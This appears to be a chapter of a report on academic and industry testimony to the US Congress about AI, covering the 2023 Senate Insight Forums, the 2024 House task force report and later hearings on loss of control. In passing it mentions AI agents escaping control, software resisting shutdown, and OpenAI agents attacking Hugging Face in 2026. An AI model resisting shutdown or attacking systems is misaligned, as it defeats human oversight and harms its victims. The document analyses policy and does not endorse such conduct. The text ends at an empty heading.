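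A second stage could examine how senators responded. *When Science Communication Meets Politics* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a possible model. It uses a topic model to sort the questions from the March 2023 House hearing with TikTok's chief executive, then codes his answers by hand to see how he avoided blame. It also describes earlier research by Perna and colleagues on 22 academic witnesses at hearings on higher education, which found that legislators emphasized testimony that suited their policy goals and downplayed the rest. If the same is true of AI hearings, a senator's follow-up questions may depend more on whether a witness agrees with them than on whether the witness is a professor or an executive.

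## The closed Senate AI Insight Forums of 2023

Bengio and Russell returned to the Senate on 6 December 2023, less than five months after their public hearing, as guests at the eighth of the nine AI Insight Forums. Neither the public nor the press could watch this session. Schumer organised the series with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

### How the forums worked

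The four organisers moderated the meetings and invited all other senators and relevant staff. Experts could attend only by invitation. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, reports that more than 65 senators attended the first forum on 13 September, where they could not ask questions. Far fewer attended later forums, and only two senators besides the organisers attended any part of the eighth.

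The organisers set aside six hours for the first forum. The second took three hours and the fourth took two. The eighth also had two hours, one for risks and one for solutions, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023). Its 17 guests would have had about seven minutes each if no senator had spoken.

Bourgon (2023) writes in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the organisers asked guests to submit written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Schumer's office put most of these online for the second to ninth forums, along with his own opening and closing remarks. It published no guest statements from the first forum. Without transcripts, readers have to rely on interviews to learn what was discussed.

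### Who took part

The best list of guests is in the appendix to the roadmap that the four organisers later published as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The list has 174 entries for 169 people, because five attended twice. The table sorts the entries by type of organisation.

| Forum | Companies and trade groups | Universities | Unions | Other non-profits | Officials and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
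| 1. Opening forum, 13 September | 19 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 31 |
| 2. Innovation, 24 October | 8 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce, 1 November | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses, 1 November | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections, 8 November | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability, 8 November | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright, 29 November | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
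| 8. AI risks, 6 December | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security, 6 December | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| All forums | 77 | 21 | 16 | 55 | 5 | 174 |

Each entry counts once, under the first post the senators listed, even if it was a former post. Tegmark counts under non-profits because the senators listed him only as president of the Future of Life Institute, although he was also a physics professor. Three guests listed under companies also had university posts: Zachary Lipton of Abridge, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI and Andrew Ng of AI Fund. Counting these three and Tegmark under universities would raise the university share from 12 to 14 per cent. University research centres count as universities, but think tanks attached to a university, such as the Hoover Institution at Stanford, count as non-profits.

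University researchers were scarcest at the first forum, which most senators attended. The only one on the list was Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who was also a fellow at Mozilla. Companies and their trade groups had 19 places, and their representatives included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. There is no official record of what Raji told the senators. The following month, she argued in *The Atlantic* that AI's present harms mattered more than its imagined future.

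### Tegmark on innovation

At the second forum, Tegmark argued that the country could get most of AI's benefits without building much more powerful systems. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) divides AI into narrow tools, general systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems that far exceed people at almost every mental task. He wanted independent audits and licences for powerful systems, and no licences for developing uncontrollable ones until people could be certain of controlling them.

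A regulator would have to decide before training whether a planned system would be controllable. Tegmark proposed reviewing a company's safety measures in advance and registering large training runs. Those steps would show how careful the company was and how much computing power it was using, but might not reveal what the finished system could do.

He also argued that early regulation would protect the industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the government authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Tegmark blamed poor oversight for the accident and feared an AI disaster would have a similar effect. But the federal government already licensed and inspected reactors in 1979, so his example mainly shows that regulators need to be competent. Electricity companies had also been cancelling reactor orders before the accident, because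 costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected.

The investor Marc Andreessen attended the same forum. A week earlier he had published a manifesto that, according to Miller, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder. Yet the working group's summary says everyone at the forum agreed that the government should spend much more on AI research.

### The forum on catastrophic risk

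Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each guest 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they assigned to AGI going disastrously or well. Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the chance of doom in double digits. Hodan Omaar, of the think tank ITIF, compared the danger to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. The contents list of Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) describes claims that AI developers are "playing God" as misleading.

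Russell objected to the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. A single number combines a judgment about how hard AI is to control with a guess about how governments will respond, so senators would have learned more from two estimates, one assuming new rules and one assuming none.

Russell also told Miller that the guests who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. The Senate did not publish the answers, so nobody outside the room can check this. If he was right, money may have influenced their beliefs, but people who expect AI to go well are also more likely to invest in it.

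In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) asked for more than he had in July. He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before fully training them, as well as before release. He hoped, as Russell had with recalls, that this would make companies invest in safety. If the government had to find the flaws, a company would benefit whenever inspectors missed one. He again suggested using the computing power needed to train models to decide which ones to check.

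He also wanted a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger, because a developer might not want to turn off a profitable system. The switch might not help with another danger he described, in which organisations gradually hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors. By the time anyone wanted to switch the systems off, banks or power companies might be unable to operate without them.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) accepted that "safe" was too vague for a legal standard and instead asked for proof before release that a system would not break specific rules. These included a ban on revealing classified information and several rules from his July testimony, such as the one against self-copying. Every copy of an open model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. But he also wrote that it was "trivially easy" to remove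 safeguards from open models, and anyone who could do that could probably remove the shutdown code too.

Ng, whose firm invests in AI companies, disagreed with both professors. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) argued that Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor. A large motor can drive a car and a small one can run a blender, but either could power a dangerous medical device or equipment for making a biological weapon. The government therefore regulates devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thought that computing power, like horsepower, was a poor measure of danger.

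Like Montgomery's proposal to regulate uses, this approach does little about a model that is dangerous before it has any customers. Unlike a motor, which does nothing until someone builds it into a machine, a model that can write code and use the internet might cause damage during testing.

Ng also estimated the chance that AI would take over and wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. He multiplied three probabilities:

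- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

The result is 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and he wanted experts to make better ones. His method is useful because it shows exactly where people disagree, but each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. An AI that could evade every other leading system would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely to get hold of weapons. If the second and third probabilities were each 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times higher. The estimate also covers only one route to extinction and leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

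Ng supported his first figure by saying that advanced AI already knew people wanted it to obey the law and avoid harm. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 presumably knew this too, which suggests that knowing what people want is not enough to make an AI do it.

Ng did want some government action. He asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies to study AI risks. He also asked it to make large platforms, such as those with 100 million users, share information with researchers and journalists. Marcus had suggested the same number of users for a compulsory safety review.

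### Researchers on present harms

Academics at other forums mostly discussed AI already in use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Miller that some products, such as software that judges job applicants from videos, did not seem to work for anyone, which is a different problem from discrimination. In his statement, he suggested that companies should have to disclose how well their systems work and that lawmakers should consider minimum performance standards for important decisions.

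Cynthia Rudin of Duke University wanted to ban models that people can't understand from areas such as health care and criminal justice, unless nobody could build an equally accurate one that people could understand. Her rule would be easier to test than a general duty to be transparent, but someone would have to look for the alternative, and a company that had paid for an opaque system would have little reason to look hard.

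Julia Stoyanovich of New York University asked for more public money for academic research on responsible AI. She was also hopeful about AI's benefits, writing in NYU Tandon's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' tracker* that AI for radiologists needed further testing and training, but that it would be irresponsible not to try.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group's roadmap was a list of areas of consensus for Senate committees to consider, not a bill. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021, so the forums only added support for it.

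The table compares some of the academics' requests with the roadmap.

| Request | Who made it | What the senators recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Bengio, Russell, Tegmark | Companies should test their systems and hold back any that can't meet industry standards; committees should work out when to require testing |
| Licences | Tegmark | Nothing |
| A central AI regulator | Tegmark | Nothing |
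| An off-switch for regulators | Bengio, Russell | Nothing |
| Registration based on computing power | Bengio, Tegmark | A focus on what systems can do, with indirect measures where tests are inadequate |
| Clearer liability for developers | Tegmark | Committees should consider whether new standards are needed |
| Understandable models for important decisions | Rudin | Committees should explore whether and when to require explanations |
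| Money for safety research | Bengio, Tegmark | Laws to support research on AI risks, and funding for NIST and the US AI Safety Institute |

The senators asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate how likely it was and how much danger it would pose, and then develop a policy. But Bengio and Russell thought dangerous systems might arrive before anyone could answer those questions, and they wanted companies to bear the burden of proof in the meantime.

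Requests for funding did much better than requests for limits. This may be because companies had many more places at the forums than universities did, or because the senators wanted proposals that both parties and a wide range of guests could agree on. Almost everyone there could support research funding, but Ng and Russell would not have agreed on licences. The published statements can't show which explanation mattered more.

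The roadmap also left out Tegmark's request for a law stating that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The only "Section 230" it mentions comes from a defence law and concerns careers for digital engineers.

### The case for open meetings

Before the forums began, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and campaign group, objected to off-the-record AI meetings for senators. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer, asking him to release the meeting materials, open future meetings to the public and include people affected by badly designed AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent", according to Miller.

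The organisers held the forums behind closed doors to allow what the working group called an "unvarnished discussion", in which experts could challenge one another. AI also fell under several committees, and the forums let senators hear about the whole subject together. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*, Young said the format would allow deep discussion while leaving decisions about legislation to the committees.

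The format seems to have worked for some attendees. Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected little from the first forum but said she learned a lot. Guests told Miller that people could speak more freely than at a hearing. One result was that the chief executive of the face-recognition company Clearview AI got a lot of speaking time at the fourth forum, while another guest said she had no time to return to discrimination by banks. The claim that people could speak more freely is weakest for the first forum, where senators couldn't ask questions.

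On 30 November 2026, after Democrats had won back the Senate, Hickok and Rotenberg repeated their objection in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), arguing that neither the press nor the public could assess the guests' claims. This is partly true. Ng's statement is online, so anyone can read his calculation and find its weaknesses. But the public can't see whether Russell or Bengio challenged it, how Ng replied, or what the executives told senators at the first forum.

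### Did secrecy help AI bills to fail?

Hickok and Rotenberg also claimed that the closed meetings contributed to the failure of bills on deceptive election content, political advertising, high-risk AI and data privacy. They argued that without public hearings, the press and public did not understand the proposals or why they were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

Their evidence for this is weak, because several AI bills failed despite public discussion. The Senate Rules Committee held an open hearing on AI and elections in September 2023 and approved Senator Klobuchar's bill against deceptive election fakes in May 2024, but the bill did not become law. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill on Section 230 also failed, although they promoted it at public hearings. The main privacy bill stalled in 2022, before the forums began.

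These cases leave open whether secrecy made a difference, because public hearings might improve a bill's chances even if most bills still fail. But Hickok and Rotenberg themselves cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Congress did not pass the bills they list even as public concern grew, so a lack of concern was probably not the main obstacle. However, people can worry about AI without knowing about any particular bill.

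The forums are more likely to have harmed legislation by delaying it. The meetings lasted until December 2023 and the roadmap came out five months later, in an election year. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. If committee chairs had been waiting for the forums to finish, they lost time, and public forums on the same timetable would have delayed them just as much. But committees held AI hearings throughout this period, so it's unclear how many bills had to wait. Interviews with committee staff could help settle this.

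Hickok and Rotenberg want the next majority leader to hold public hearings early in the new Congress and set a timetable for legislation. Senators who still want private discussions could record them and release the transcripts a few months later, with any classified information removed. Some guests would be less frank, but other people could check their claims.

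## University experts in House hearings and the 2024 House task force

On 8 March 2023, the day Venkatasubramanian testified to a Senate committee, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing called "Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) lists four witnesses. The only one from a university was Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who joined OpenAI later that year. The others were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired a think tank; Scott Crowder, a vice president of IBM; and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whom the Democratic minority had chosen.

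### Mądry on dependence on a few models

In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) worried more about what other companies would build on chatbots than about the chatbots themselves. He described an AI supply chain that starts with a few "base models", such as the one behind ChatGPT, which cost so much to develop that very few companies can compete. Other companies adapt a base model to a task such as summarising interviews, and a third group combines several of those tools into a product. An employer that buys hiring software may be several steps away from the company that trained the underlying model. More than 900 organisations were already building on OpenAI's models.

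Everything built on a base model may inherit its flaws. Mądry imagined a base model biased against applicants from a particular high school. The school's graduates would struggle to find a job anywhere, because different employers' software would reject them for the same hidden reason.

A hypothetical example shows why shared mistakes are worse than unrelated ones. Suppose a good candidate applies to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects one good candidate in ten. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject the candidate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all share one model's mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

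Mądry gave three reasons why AI is poorly suited to long supply chains, which work well for ordinary software. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves. The systems may have learned from overlapping data, so one may not catch the other's mistakes. And no developer can guarantee how well its system will perform, so the next company in the chain cannot rely on a set level of performance.

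He then asked who should be responsible if the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law found the hiring software discriminatory. It could be the employer, the seller of the software, whoever chose the data, or the developer of the base model. He warned that a system might fail even though everyone involved had met their duty of care. A rejected applicant could not then win a negligence claim against any of them. This is a stronger argument for strict liability than most the senators heard.

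Mądry's high school example was hypothetical, and he did not cite a measured case of many employers rejecting the same people. His forecast about competition now looks too pessimistic, since Meta, DeepSeek and others have released capable models that anyone can download. But models from different companies can share weaknesses if they were trained on much of the same internet text.

Mądry also warned lawmakers against treating AI like a person. Some laws require officials or companies to give reasons for a decision. He thought it would be a mistake to meet that duty by asking a chatbot why it decided as it did, because its explanation can sound convincing without being right. When he asked ChatGPT how many countries' names start with V, it answered that there were none, and it repeated the answer when he asked it to confirm. The explanations that Venkatasubramanian wanted for people refused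 a benefit would therefore have to come from testing the system rather than asking it.

Mądry asked for audits and a legal framework for decisions made by AI, but did not propose an agency or a bill. According to MIT News, he told members that the government should start by asking companies what their algorithms were for and whether anyone could explain them. He told the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, that he was "extremely worried" about what would happen if the government didn't ask.

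### Hickok on guardrails, laws and expertise

Hickok spoke for a research and campaign group, not a university. She had run recruitment technology at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, and left the corporate world after seeing that such software could reject people for reasons unrelated to the job. Hickok (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, answered no to the hearing's question, saying that the country lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and expertise in government to manage AI.

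She asked Congress to pass laws to make algorithms more transparent and less biased, and to hear from people whom AI had harmed, such as those wrongly identified by face recognition. She called Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an AI agency a good starting point. She also pointed out that the government spent huge sums on research and technology contracts without requiring the recipients to account for their algorithms. Congress could make this a condition of federal funding without creating a new regulator, though the condition would not apply to companies that receive no such funding.

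Hickok told the members that Americans were "more concerned than excited" about AI, but her footnote cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the largest group, 45 per cent, was equally concerned and excited.

Her most practical request was for the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to finish its long-delayed guidance on how agencies use AI. Congress had required the guidance in a 2020 law. The office issued it in March 2024, a year after she testified, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. President Biden had ordered the guidance between her testimony and its release, so her testimony was at most one of several influences.

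The chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, agreed with Hickok that the country is unprepared, though this did not commit her to any particular law. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, she said in closing that she didn't think "we are ready for what is going to happen".

### Standards, incidents and access at House Science

The House Science Committee held a hearing on 22 June 2023. Two of the five witnesses had university posts. Dewey Murdick directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, was a fellow at Harvard. The other three were Jason Matheny, president of the RAND research organisation; Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; and the investor Shahin Farshchi. Matheny had previously led Murdick's centre, which he founded in 2019 with $55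 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Murdick wanted common standards for testing AI and a system for collecting reports of incidents in which it caused harm. Incident reports can reveal a fault that no single company or victim would recognise as a pattern. They are hard to interpret without knowing how much people use each product. Ten reports about a chatbot with one million users, for example, represent a rate 20 times higher than fifty reports about a chatbot with 100 million users. Companies also have a reason not to report their own failures. Aviation partly solved this problem in the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes in confidence and giving them some protection from penalties.

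Chowdhury wanted outside researchers to have access to AI models and legal protection for testing them. A company's terms of use may forbid the tests most likely to find a dangerous flaw, and a researcher who runs them anyway could lose their account or face a lawsuit under anti-hacking law. That August, Chowdhury helped organise a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. The exercise showed that companies will sometimes volunteer their products for outsiders to attack, but legal protection matters most when a company hasn't agreed to the testing.

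Two of the committee's subcommittees held another hearing on managing AI risk that October, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023). By then several House committees were each studying AI within their own field, and none was responsible for the whole subject.

### How the task force worked

In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, set up the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI who had founded a video game company, was the chair, and Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was the co-chair. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the members' job as setting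 out the regulatory standards and the action by Congress that AI required.

Task force members held hearings and roundtables and consulted more than 100 experts. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) mentions business leaders, government officials, technical experts, academics and legal scholars.

At least one academic heard by the task force was also an adviser to a civil-rights organisation. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) appeared three days after the task force's report and contains 15 comments on it. In one, Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, named herself and three advisers to her organisation among the experts the task force had heard. One of the three was Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist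 at Haverford College who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A count by employer would put Friedler with the universities, although Wiley presented her as one of several civil-rights voices. The share of experts employed by universities is therefore only a rough guide to how much independent scientific advice the members received.

The task force's report came out on 17 December 2024 and has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. One of its guiding principles is to ask whether a problem is new. If a bank uses AI to discriminate against borrowers, for example, the law already forbids this, and Congress may need only to help regulators detect it. Other principles are to act step by step and to leave regulation to the agencies that already supervise each sector.

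### Which academic advice the report resembles

The task force members wrote the recommendations in their own name, so a recommendation that matches a professor's testimony shows agreement but not influence. The table compares four of the report's positions with advice academics had already given.

| Subject | The members' position | Academic advice that resembles it | Academic advice they did not adopt |
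|---|---|---|---|
| Research | More federal support for AI research and standards | Murdick on standards; Stoyanovich on public research money | Bengio's target of spending as much on safety as on making AI more capable |
| Evaluation | Better testing methods, with industry in the lead | Mądry's warning that AI has no performance guarantees | Marcus's compulsory outside review before release |
| Regulation | Existing agencies, sector by sector | Venkatasubramanian's focus on how organisations use AI | A central AI agency, as Marcus, Bengio and Russell wanted |
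| Open models | Keep them available and watch for evidence of harm | Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues on added risk | Bengio's call to stop releasing large models |

The advice to support research was the easiest to accept, because academics, companies and both parties wanted that support. The House Science Committee had already approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024. The bill would give researchers access to shared computing power.

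The agreement on evaluation is only partial. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the members' support for "evidence-based, industry-led testing". He thought current evaluations often relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. Mądry would probably have agreed with that criticism. But even if an industry-led process produces better tests, it can still leave each company to decide whether to run them and what to do with a bad result. Marcus and Vallor wanted people outside the company to make those decisions.

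Academic influence is hardest to establish on sector-based regulation. Montgomery of IBM had asked the Senate for something similar, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) said the findings and recommendations "closely align" with its own call for sector-specific, risk-based rules. Lieu, whose idea for an AI agency Hickok had praised, led a task force that preferred existing regulators. He had wanted a commission to study the agency's design first, so he may not have seen this as a defeat.

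Mądry's testimony reveals a gap in the sector-based plan. If hiring software, a loan program and a hospital's record system all used the same faulty base model, the employment, banking and health regulators would each see some of the damage, but none would be responsible for the model. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, praised the report for placing responsibility on everyone in a system's life, from developers to the organisations that use it. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle Mądry's question, because a regulator still has to decide which company must fix the fault, and companies that share a duty can each wait for another to act.

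The members could choose between two academic positions on open models. Bengio thought that releasing a powerful model was dangerous because nobody could take it back. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues recommended asking how much harm an open model would add to what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. By that test, a model that repeats a dangerous recipe from a textbook adds little. The members' position is closer to this second view. It is also close to the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had found too little evidence for restrictions that July. As with sector-based regulation, the members could have drawn on either source. The test works well for models already in use, but it is less useful for regulating the next, more capable model, whose added risk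 nobody has measured yet.

### How the report treats catastrophic risk

The report contains almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for safety rules on advanced AI, found that the word "catastrophic" occurs once in 273 pages, in a footnote. It also found no discussion of AI agents escaping human control. In its view, the passages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were based on the assumption that AI would never be able to coach a terrorist effectively.

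The missing word alone is weak evidence, since members could have discussed the same dangers in other terms. But Chilson, who has the opposite politics on this question, read the report in much the same way. He praised it for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. The omission is probably real, because both a critic and an admirer of the report describe it.

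Bengio, Russell and Amodei had described these dangers to the Senate in July 2023, 17 months earlier. The members' rule of waiting for evidence works badly for irreversible harms. Hickok had suggested this when she told the House that waiting for harms to emerge "may be too late".

The principle of looking for new problems should also have led the members to consider loss of control. Agencies already deal with discrimination and fraud, which existed before AI, but no agency had the job of dealing with software that resists being switched off. According to Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's director, the members accepted that some AI risks were new because they came from new abilities.

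A task force that used the same standard today would have to treat the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a demonstrable harm. The attack was a real break-in with a known victim, though it was not a catastrophe.

Most of the published criticism came from campaigners. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025) argued that after two years of deliberation Congress needed to make decisions. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected to acting only after harm had occurred and wanted developers to design for safety from the start. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute thought the members described harms such as discrimination and job losses well but offered few meaningful ways to reduce them.

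Nelson was the only one of the 15 commentators whom Iyer and Hendrix identified as a professor. She had been acting head of the White House science office while it was drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so she had reason to welcome a report that endorsed some of the same protections. She approved of its treatment of privacy, civil rights, workers and deepfakes, and did not mention loss of control. She also wrote that Congress had "mostly failed to act" and that the next Congress should pass AI legislation.

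### What the House did next

Congress had only a few working days left when the report came out. Jeffries hoped it would be "instructive for enlightened legislative action", according to his office's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* judged quick action unlikely, and Obernolte did not know whether the task force would continue. FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report* includes his account of a meeting the week before with the incoming Trump administration's technology team.

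The task force mostly left open whether federal law should displace state laws on AI, so its report gave the House little guidance when it had to decide the question soon afterward. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained that the report "completely punts" on the issue. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, thought it highlighted the benefits of one national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded from it that Congress should not cut off the states' power to protect people.

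In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Obernolte supported the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. It went well beyond the report's step-by-step approach because it would have suspended state protections before Congress had agreed on any federal ones.

Obernolte followed up more directly on the research recommendations by reintroducing the CREATE AI Act in March 2025, although the bill was older than the task force. Cooperation between the parties on AI more broadly became less formal, and in December 2025 House Democrats created their own AI commission, with Lieu as one of its leaders.

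Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot and Nothing* describes a later committee report that draws on House testimony by Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor and former White House adviser on AI. The committee warned that hostile states or other groups might misuse AI to develop biological agents, a danger the Center for AI Policy had accused the task force of assuming away. It also urged the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI to keep the United States ahead of its adversaries.

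## Who has warned Congress of loss of control since 2023

Since Bengio and Russell testified in July 2023, former employees of AI companies have given many of the warnings about loss of control at formal hearings. University computer scientists still give the same warnings on Capitol Hill, but mostly at informal sessions that leave no official record.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

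On 17 September 2024 the Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. William Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff, Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

Toner and Harris also had university posts. Toner was a director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Harris taught at Berkeley, although Justin Hendrix's transcript of the hearing (2024) lists him as an adviser to a policy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. The hearing was titled "Insiders' Perspectives", so the senators presumably invited them more for their previous jobs than their current ones.

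Toner (2024) focused her written testimony on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject where she saw the widest gap between conversations inside leading AI companies and those among policymakers. She said many people at these companies thought they might build AGI within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. She said many of them also believed it could lead to human extinction.

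Saunders thought AGI could arrive in as little as three years and said nobody knew how to keep it under control. He also told the senators that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Mitchell and Harris said less about loss of control. Mitchell discussed how companies test and document their systems, and Harris argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work.

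### What an insider knows and a professor doesn't

Insiders at AI companies can give Congress information that outside professors don't have. They can say who was able to steal GPT-4, describe unreleased systems, and report whether managers followed the company's own safety rules.

They can also report what their colleagues believe, but this is weaker evidence. Toner's account suggests that the companies' talk of extinction is not just marketing, but people who sincerely believe in the risk can still be wrong. It is also hard to know how common the belief is, because people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Congress could ask the companies to let an independent body survey their employees anonymously.

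Even senior insiders may know less than outsiders would expect. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Companies can also discourage former staff from talking. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

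Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI almost two and a half years before he testified to the Senate in September 2026. Most of what he said about recent events came from published reports and other people's statements, so he testified more as a forecaster than as an eyewitness.

Professors are usually better placed than former employees to show that a problem is general. When Russell told senators that amateur players could beat superhuman Go programs, other researchers could repeat the experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI could check Saunders's account of its security that way, although Congress could have asked the company for records. Professors can also compare several companies, and most have no former AI company employer to resent or protect.

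### Lawmakers start raising the subject themselves

In July 2023 hardly any senator asked Bengio or Russell how people might lose control of AI. Two years later, House members were raising the subject without prompting from a scientist. On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on American leadership in AI. The transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present. The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

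The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what surprises might follow if AI began to automate AI research. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi called this progress but thought members were still far too preoccupied with beating China.

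On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and others. According to AP, members raised worries ranging from fake pornography to federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank ITIF, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Beall, who also took part, warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected national security.

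The professor AP quoted, Spencer Overton, teaches law at George Washington University. He told members that voters expected them, rather than companies, to provide protection. His advice about who should act was sensible, but it could not help Crane decide how likely destruction was.

Two weeks later, university scientists did address that question at a public discussion Senator Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, lists Tegmark and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, on the panel. Two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also took part. Sanders said there had been no serious discussion of the threat in the Senate. He overlooked Blumenthal's subcommittee, though its members had spent much of their time on other subjects.

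### September 2026

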